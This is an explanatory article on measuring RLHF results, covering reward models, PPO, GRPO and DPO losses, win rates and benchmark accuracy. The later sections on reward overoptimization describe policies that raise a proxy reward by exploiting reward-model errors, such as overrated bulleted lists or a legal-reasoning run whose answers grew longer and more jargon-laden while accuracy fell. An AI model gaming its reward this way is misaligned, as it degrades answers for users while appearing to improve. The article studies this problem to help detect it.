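# Measuring what RLHF improves: training loss, reward, benchmark scores and model-graded preference

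## What does RLHF train a model to do, and which numbers are used to judge the result?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and further training moves the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits aims that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful reply or a readable summary. Christiano and colleagues applied it in 2017 to agents playing Atari games. OpenAI used it for general instruction-following in early 2022 with InstructGPT, and used nearly the same recipe for ChatGPT at the end of that year. Most large developers then adopted it.

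*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from the internet. Instruction tuning comes before RLHF, and training on verifiable rewards often comes after it. A program computes these rewards by checking an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Reinforcement learning as a whole takes a growing share of the computing power. RLHF is still used for tasks that have no answer key, which also makes its results hard to measure.

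### From demonstrations to a reward model

The RLHF pipeline is still roughly the one that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described for InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. A team of about 40 contractors therefore wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability that the model gives to each word of a written answer.

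Trainers then use two copies of the fine-tuned model. They train one, called the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. They keep the other, called the reference model, frozen and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives six to 36 pairs per prompt. The rankings record which outputs they preferred, but not whether any of those outputs were good or true.

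To turn rankings into scores, trainers assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden strength r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

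The reward model estimates these strengths. Trainers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by swapping the output layer for one that yields a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average of this loss over all labelled pairs, with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

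Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model assigns a 73% probability to the labeler's choice, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler had picked the other answer, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.31. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, each has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

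Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same probability of 0.73 and the same loss of 0.31. The loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so the overall level of the scores is arbitrary and may differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 1.2 alone is therefore weak evidence of how good an answer is. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

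The reward model also predicts human preferences imperfectly, and the preference data it learns from is noisy. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data was used in training, and 69.6% of the choices made by other labelers.

### Raising the reward without drifting too far

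In the last stage no person grades anything. The policy produces answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score that training pushes up is the proxy reward, since it stands in for the human judgment that would be too slow and costly to collect at every step. The full objective subtracts a penalty:

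maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over prompts and over answers that the policy π samples. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the reference model π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement. With β at 0.1, an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model gets a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, so a reward of 1.2 counts as 0.97.

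Trainers accept this limitation because the reward model was trained on answers much like the reference model's. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and a policy optimized for them can earn more reward while its answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made the basis of a training method. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). For the earlier pair with rewards 1.2 and 0.2, this policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better-scored answer against the other by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. In both cases it only reweights answers that the reference model could already have given,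 so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Turning the proportions into probabilities would require a sum over every possible answer, so practical algorithms approach the solution indirectly.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples a batch of answers and trains an additional network to predict their reward. PPO makes words more probable when they lead to more reward than predicted, and less probable when they lead to less. To keep one batch from damaging the policy, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any word's probability more than about 20% from its value at sampling time. In RLHF, the KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward.

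*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use the prediction network. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO keeps the clipping rule and adds the KL penalty directly to the loss.

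Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the ideal policy backwards, so that the reward becomes β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when two answers to one prompt meet. Put into the reward-model loss, this gives a loss on the policy itself, which trainers can minimise on the labelled pairs:

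loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)])

### Four kinds of number

Every run of this pipeline produces several figures, and people cite all of them as evidence of improvement. The figures differ in whose answers they cover and in who or what grades those answers.

| Number | Answers it covers | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Reward model and DPO: labelled pairs in a fixed dataset. PPO and GRPO: the policy's own samples | Reward model and DPO: the labelers' recorded choices. PPO and GRPO: the reward model |
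| Reward | The policy's own answers, usually to training prompts | The reward model |
| Benchmark accuracy | The policy's answers to questions with a known answer | An answer key |
| Win rate | The policy's answers beside a baseline's answers to the same prompts | People, or a language model prompted to act as judge |

A loss on a fixed dataset concerns texts that some other model may have written and that the policy might never produce. Reward does concern what the policy writes now, but its grader is the very model whose approval training has been seeking. (A DPO run has no such grader. What its logs usually show as reward is the log-ratio in the DPO loss, computed on the dataset's answers.)

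Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that the model gets right. Of the four measures, it is the one whose grading is hardest to corrupt, but it also covers the narrowest range of what models do. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used OpenAI's models for, compared with roughly 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, add that benchmarks of knowledge and logic largely miss qualities such as helpfulness.

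A win rate is the share of prompts on which a grader prefers the model's answer to a baseline's answer, so it depends on the baseline. For InstructGPT, the graders were human labelers, and the usual baseline was the largest model fine-tuned with supervised learning alone.

Two more measures are called "accuracy", although neither checks whether an answer is true. Reward-model accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Likelihood ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues stress that the two accuracies can differ, and that both use answers already in a dataset, while a win rate uses answers the policy has just generated.

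### Preferred and correct

The claim that RLHF made a model better can mean that graders prefer its answers more often or that its answers are correct more often. Lambert gives an example that shows the difference, though for another purpose. The untuned model Llama 3.1 405B, asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, named George W. Bush and then continued with disconnected text about state governors, a gambling law and scraps of web-page data. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush in a clean sentence and added the dates of his two terms. Both answers would pass a check for the correct name, but almost any reader would readily prefer the second.

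Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 factual questions correctly before training, and the same 70 afterwards, but in tidier prose. Its benchmark accuracy stays at 70%, but its win rate against the earlier version could reach 90%, because a grader can prefer the tidier answer even when both are wrong. Accuracy can also rise without the win rate showing an improvement. If training instead corrects an arithmetic slip in each of ten long solutions and leaves the wording unchanged, accuracy rises to 80%, but a grader who doesn't check the arithmetic has no reason to prefer either version, so the win rate is 50%.

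Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But when Ouyang and colleagues trained with PPO against the reward model alone, scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training greatly reduced these drops but hardly changed labelers' preferences, so a team that tracked only the win rate would have had little reason to do it.

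Preference and correctness overlap. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, and labelers presumably dislike errors they can see. How heavily labelers penalize errors also depends on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model was trained on slightly different criteria from those used to judge the result.

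Later projects have sometimes, but not always, found a trade-off between preference ratings and benchmark scores. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* cites the developers of the Qwen models, who reported in 2023 that DPO improved their results with human graders but lowered their benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team released a version of its model with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over versions that model judges liked more. In Tülu 3, however, the DPO stage made the model chattier and also better at mathematics and code. The trade-off is common enough to check for, but the objective doesn't make it inevitable.

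Training on a reward that tracks correctness can directly improve correctness. The *DeepSeekMath* team trained its reward model on whether solutions reached the right answer, and GRPO then raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the team sampled many answers per question, the majority answer was right more often than before training, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not improve. Training had made right answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve, as one would expect from an objective that reweights the reference model's answers. The team suspected that the share did not improve partly because its training questions were narrow and its sampling method was simple.

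## What does a falling training loss show?

Training adjusts a model to lower a loss, so a falling loss shows that the optimiser is working. It doesn't show that the model's answers are improving unless lower loss goes with better answers. For the losses used to train a policy, that link is weak or absent, for reasons that differ between losses.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the training loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the demonstrations, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Researchers often report the exponential of this average, the perplexity. A loss of 1.5 means a perplexity of about 4.5, as if the model were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. Researchers also compute the loss on validation data, which they keep out of training. If validation loss rises while training loss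 still falls, they usually conclude that the model has begun to memorise its training examples and that training should stop.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT's supervised model for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations, although it was overfitting on validation loss after the first. Longer training still improved both human ratings and reward-model scores, so they chose their final supervised model by its reward-model score. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and found that perplexity on held-out text rose as the answers got better. They therefore used 50 held-out prompts to pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

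Loss can change without a matching change in quality because a demonstration is only one of many good answers. Suppose a question has ten equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 10%. The loss on the whole answer is −log 0.1, or 2.3, whichever one a labeler wrote. Suppose further training then puts 91% on one of the ten and 1% on each of the others. If labelers are equally likely to write any of them, the average loss rises to about 4.2, even though the model's answers are as good as before.

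The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 examples for 15 epochs. After each epoch, a model judge compared its answers to 100 held-out prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. The checkpoint with the highest win rate, from epoch 11, scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test that also relies on a model judge. Another checkpoint, used in the paper's comparison with held-out loss, scored 16.5%. The same judge picked the checkpoint and graded the test, so some of that lead may reflect the judge's preferences.

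### Why PPO and GRPO losses stay near zero

PPO and GRPO runs also log a loss, but it is a different kind of quantity. In its simplest form it is

loss = −average of [A · log π(y|x)]

where A, the advantage, is an answer's reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up course, gives two reasons for not reading this as an ordinary loss. It needs fresh answers from the current policy, whereas a supervised loss uses a fixed dataset. And its value does not approximate the expected reward, even on average. Programmers use it because its slope, at the moment of sampling, points in the direction that raises expected reward.

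After the first step on a batch, the loss is no longer connected to performance, and the chapter concludes that "the loss function means nothing." Training can push the loss toward minus infinity by making one below-average answer less and less probable, and the policy's performance will usually collapse along the way.

PPO and GRPO replace the log-probability with a ratio, the answer's probability now divided by its probability when sampled. At the start of each update the ratio is 1, so the loss is simply minus the average advantage. GRPO centres the advantages within each group of answers, which makes that average zero however good the policy is:

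| Rewards in the group | Share correct | Advantages | Loss at the start of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 75% | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 0 |

The slope is not zero in any of these rows, so training still raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. Then the policy produces a new batch, the ratios return to 1, and the loss starts again from zero. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. The loss is therefore exactly zero both for a policy that gets every answer right and for one that gets every answer wrong.

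PPO's advantages also average about zero, as long as its prediction network stays accurate as the policy changes. Simpler methods centre the rewards too. For example, the short program in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* subtracts the batch's mean reward from every reward, so adding five points to all of them would leave the loss unchanged.

The logged loss can move away from zero for several reasons, but answer quality is not one of them. If the trainer takes several steps on one batch, the loss dips below zero as the policy shifts toward the better answers. In the group with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, clipping at 20% removes any incentive to push the loss below about −0.2. Answer length also affects the version of the loss that averages over all tokens in the group, which is given in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training program. If the two right answers have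 100 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 110 each, that loss starts at +0.05.

The KL penalty can make the loss rise as training proceeds. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, one user worked out that with a single update per batch, the whole logged loss was β times the KL divergence. The non-zero gradients showed that the policy was still learning. A rising loss in such a run means only that the policy is moving away from the reference model. Hugging Face's program now sets β to zero by default, since several studies found that GRPO works without the penalty. In the practitioner guide *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay warns that a GRPO loss may rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run.

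### DPO can lower its loss without reordering the answers

DPO's loss curve looks more trustworthy because the dataset is fixed and the loss falls steadily, but the loss only measures how far the policy has shifted probability from the rejected answer toward the chosen one, relative to the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so every pair has a loss of −log σ(0), or about 0.69. The reference model may strongly favor the rejected answer in a pair, in which case the loss can fall while the policy still favors that answer.

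Chen and colleagues worked out how far the loss has to fall. Let c be the log of the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected answer, log(π_ref(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)). The DPO loss on the pair can then take this form:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x)) + c])

The policy ranks the pair correctly when it gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one, so that the logarithm inside the brackets is zero or more. Because σ always increases, this happens if and only if

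loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

This is their Theorem 4.1. When c = 10, the reference model gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the loss must then fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the policy makes the chosen answer more probable. At a loss of 0.40, after more than three-quarters of that fall, the policy still gives the rejected answer 18 times the probability of the chosen one. If the reference model instead ranks the pair correctly by the same margin (c = −10), the loss could rise to 1.31 before the policy got the order wrong.

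A c of 10 is small for real data. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers are far less probable than short ones, and labelers often prefer the longer answer. In one pair from Chen and colleagues, the labeler chose a paragraph of advice about VPN services over a reply that was only "You're welcome." For that pair c is 457.6, so with β at 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰. At the best checkpoint it averaged 3.05, well above its starting value.

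Researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order. Likelihood ranking accuracy did not improve much until the model had heavily overfit.

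Published models show the same pattern. On a set of comparisons with several human votes each, four models tuned with DPO or RLHF had likelihood ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for answer length. Chen and colleagues also calculated what perfect optimisation would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds for that answer by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). If three in four raters prefer it and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is enough to overturn odds of 22,000 to one against it. Across a range of β values, the median ideal accuracy for these models was between 93% and 99%. The low accuracies therefore come mostly from training falling short of the objective's optimum.

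Low ranking accuracy does not prove that a model's answers are bad. Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality, and point out that a model could classify preference pairs very well and still write poorly. They also used GPT-4 to judge 500 of the Pythia model's answers against the reference model's at successive checkpoints. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but once the policy had moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Training loss and test loss were both still falling, so a check for ordinary overfitting would not have revealed the problem.

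### How answers outside the data escape the loss

Chen and colleagues suspected that optimizing the margins too strongly damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) gave a more general explanation in *Preference learning made easy*. They proved with counterexamples that a policy can have a lower DPO loss than another without having a higher win rate.

One reason is that the loss covers only the answers in the dataset. Consider a case much like theirs, with one prompt and three possible answers. Everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but the data contains only the comparison of A with B. With β = 1, two different policies can reach the same loss:

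| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| First trained policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Second trained policy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The first trained policy gives A half the probability that the reference model does, and B an eighth. Its odds of A against B are therefore four times the reference model's, so the loss is −log σ(log 4) = −log 0.8, or 0.22. If a tie counts as half a win, the policy scores an average of 0.8 when it answers A, 0.4 when it answers B and 0.1 when it answers C, which it does three times in four. Its win rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.26. The policy ranks A above B, in line with the labels, but gives C, the worst answer, most of the time.

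The second trained policy changes the odds of A against B by the same factor, so it has the same loss, but it wins 72% of the time. The loss does not distinguish the two policies because it does not include the probability of C.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, make the same point with contradictory labels. If one labeler prefers the first of two answers and another prefers the second, a policy minimises the loss if it splits its probability evenly between them, but also if it puts all its probability on a third answer that no labeler has seen. They then trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the pair less probable. Real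 datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a language model can shift probability to far more unseen answers than the small network could.

Fresh samples remove this first problem, but Zhang and Ranganath show that a second remains. The DPO loss treats the policy's log-ratios as predictions of how often raters will prefer one answer to another, and a policy can predict this badly and still have a high win rate. In one of their examples, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. One policy changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.07 and 0.33, and another changes them to 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. Even with new samples and exact preference probabilities, the first policy has the lower loss (0.59 against 0.64). Yet it has a slightly lower win rate (0.69 against 0.70) and has moved slightly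 further from the reference model. The second policy has a higher loss because it almost eliminates C, the worst answer, which implies that raters would prefer B to C 97% of the time instead of 60%.

The differences in that example are tiny, and a counterexample only shows that a mismatch is possible. How often it matters in training has to be measured.

### When DPO starts to do harm

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the policy moved further from the reference model. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while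 the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Across checkpoints, Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relation between win rate and loss, or between win rate and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher log-ratio. With IPO, that share had a weak positive relation to win rate, but only because the larger models did better on both. Chen and colleagues had used a different dataset and compared the policy with a different baseline, so the decline in win rate is unlikely to be specific to one setup, though both teams used fairly small models and GPT-4 as the judge.

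DPO logs often also show an alarming fall in the probability of the chosen answers. Some fall is expected, because trainers have usually fine-tuned the reference model on those answers, and almost any movement away from it makes them less probable. In the summarisation runs, win rates first rose as this probability fell, and dropped only after it had fallen further. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces much of the change to a small set of outlier tokens, which helps explain how answers can improve while the chosen ones become less probable. The paper adds a term to the loss to keep the total probability of the chosen and rejected answers, adjusted for length, from falling. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this brought a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

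As a simpler precaution, Zhang and Ranganath recommend saving checkpoints during DPO training and choosing among them by win rate. This takes more work than reading a loss from a log, because each checkpoint has to answer a set of held-out prompts and a grader has to compare the answers. The advice also explains why many teams already stopped DPO after about one epoch, even when validation loss gave no reason to.

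Training loss was informative in one of their own experiments. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 72 settings, covering many variants of the RLHF objective, and runs that ended with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate on test prompts. Training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective, the value of β or the quality of the preference model did. These objectives are built from estimated preferences over the policy's own answers, so a run that optimises one more successfully should win more often. However, the experiment compared whole runs, so it doesn't show that the loss can be used to pick the best checkpoint within a single run.

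### What the loss is still good for

Validation loss is most useful when it measures the model's task, as it does for a reward model. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which built a system that revises answers in response to written feedback, saved its reward model every ten steps and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, from step 80 of 94. It trained the model for no more than one epoch because reward models of this kind overfit after that.

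In the InstructGPT project, the same loss revealed a flaw in the training setup. Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data because each output appeared in up to eight comparisons. When they put all the comparisons for a prompt into one update, the model no longer overfitted, and both validation loss and accuracy improved.

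Some losses have a known starting value, which makes bugs easy to spot. A DPO run should start at 0.69, and if it doesn't, the trainer may have loaded the wrong reference model. A loss that suddenly jumps by several orders of magnitude or becomes NaN usually means that the learning rate is too high or a batch is corrupt. A loss can also be too low. If raters pick the more popular answer 80% of the time, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.50 on new labels, so a training loss far below that is a sign that the model has memorised individual choices. DPO losses aren't comparable between runs with different values of β. A policy that has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer by 10 has a loss of 0.31 when β is 0.1 and 0.64 when β is 0.01.

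For PPO and GRPO, the other quantities in the log are more useful than the loss. Hugging Face's program records the KL divergence when the KL penalty is on, the entropy of the policy's token predictions, the share of tokens affected by clipping and the share of answers cut off at the length limit. A sharp fall in entropy can mean that the policy has started to repeat itself, and heavy clipping can mean that its updates are too large. The program also records the share of prompts for which every answer earned the same reward, because those prompts contribute nothing to learning. These figures help to diagnose a faulty run, but only the average reward in the log scores the answers themselves.

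## Why can reward rise while answers get worse?

The average reward comes from a reward model that makes mistakes, and training favours any high-scoring answer, including those the reward model overrates. Early in a run, most high-scoring answers are good, so quality rises with reward. Later, producing overrated answers may be the main way left to raise the score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 49% each and C a probability of 2%, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose a reward model scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. It badly overrates C, but C is so rare that the reward model still correctly ranks about 92% of the pairs of different answers drawn from the reference model. The ideal policy then depends on β, the strength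 of the KL penalty:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.69 | 0.47 |

With the stronger penalty, training mostly moves probability from B to A, and the answers improve. With the weaker penalty, training moves most of the probability to C, and the answers become much worse than before training, although the reward is the highest of the three.

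Not every error in a reward model makes answers worse as reward rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so optimising its scores does no harm. Random errors are also fairly harmless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if true quality is normally distributed and the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy reward always means higher expected quality. If the noise and true quality have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward raises expected quality by half a point.

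Answers get worse only if the reward model's errors favour the answers that training makes more common. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly when the policy moves away from the answers that the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

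### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of the labelers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both scores, but didn't use the gold score to train the policy.

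They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the distribution of returned answers has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original policy.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge, so the gold model has flaws of its own. Scores on a single prompt jump about like this, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL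 divergence, they fitted two laws for the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the starting policy. The constants α and β are fitted to each method's results. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold reward first rises, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

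The slope of the best-of-n curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25 when d = 2.5, and is back to zero at d = 5. In the experiments, the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d. If it rose by one point per unit of d here, the logged reward would be 2.5 at the peak and 5.0 when the gold reward was back to zero. Best-of-n needs about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach d = 2.5 but about 200 billion to reach d = 5, so it would not get that far in practice.

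For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β log d − β. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β · e^(α/β − 1), and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at d = 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training.

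Larger proxy reward models lowered β in the PPO runs, while α stayed nearly constant. More preference data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave substantially better gold scores, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

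In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but the gold reward at any given distance from that policy was the same with or without the penalty. Its effect was much like that of stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

No KL divergence is safe in general. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of the run the answers were longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger held-out set had fallen by 43 percentage points.

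Another precaution is to collect new human labels during training and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. If α and β stay the same in every round, the second law implies that splitting a run into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. In experiments reviewed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining also slowed overoptimization, with each round helping less than the one before.

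The synthetic design leaves out the errors of human labelers, who sometimes prefer answers that only look right. Because a gold model defines quality, the design can't show what happens when a policy exploits those errors.

### Three readings of reward

Real runs have no gold model, but teams can still take three different readings, all of which tend to appear under the name "reward":

| Reading | What it can reveal | What it misses |
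|---|---|---|
| Reward on training prompts | Training that has stalled or collapsed | Gains that don't carry over to new prompts, and errors in the reward model |
| The same reward model's score on held-out prompts | Gains confined to the training prompts | Errors in the reward model that the policy can exploit on any prompt |
| An independent reward model's score | Errors peculiar to the reward model used in training | Errors that both reward models share |

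Suppose a policy learns to turn every answer into a bulleted list because the reward model overrates lists. Its reward rises about as much on held-out prompts as on training prompts, since the trick works on both. Only a second reward model that doesn't overrate lists would show the problem. Each reward model has its own arbitrary scale, so the safest measure is how often the second model scores the policy's answer above the reference model's answer to the same prompt.

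In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues describe a 2022 test in which a team at Anthropic split its preference data and trained one reward model to drive RLHF and another to measure the results. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the policy moved further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this kind of test understates the problem, because the two reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, reward models built on other pretrained models scored its picks significantly lower than reward models built on the same pretrained model did.

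They also graded RLHF policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen that data. The PaLM 2 win rates showed more cases in which the policy got worse as it moved away from the reference model. An evaluator is therefore more informative when it shares neither pretraining nor preference labels with the reward model.

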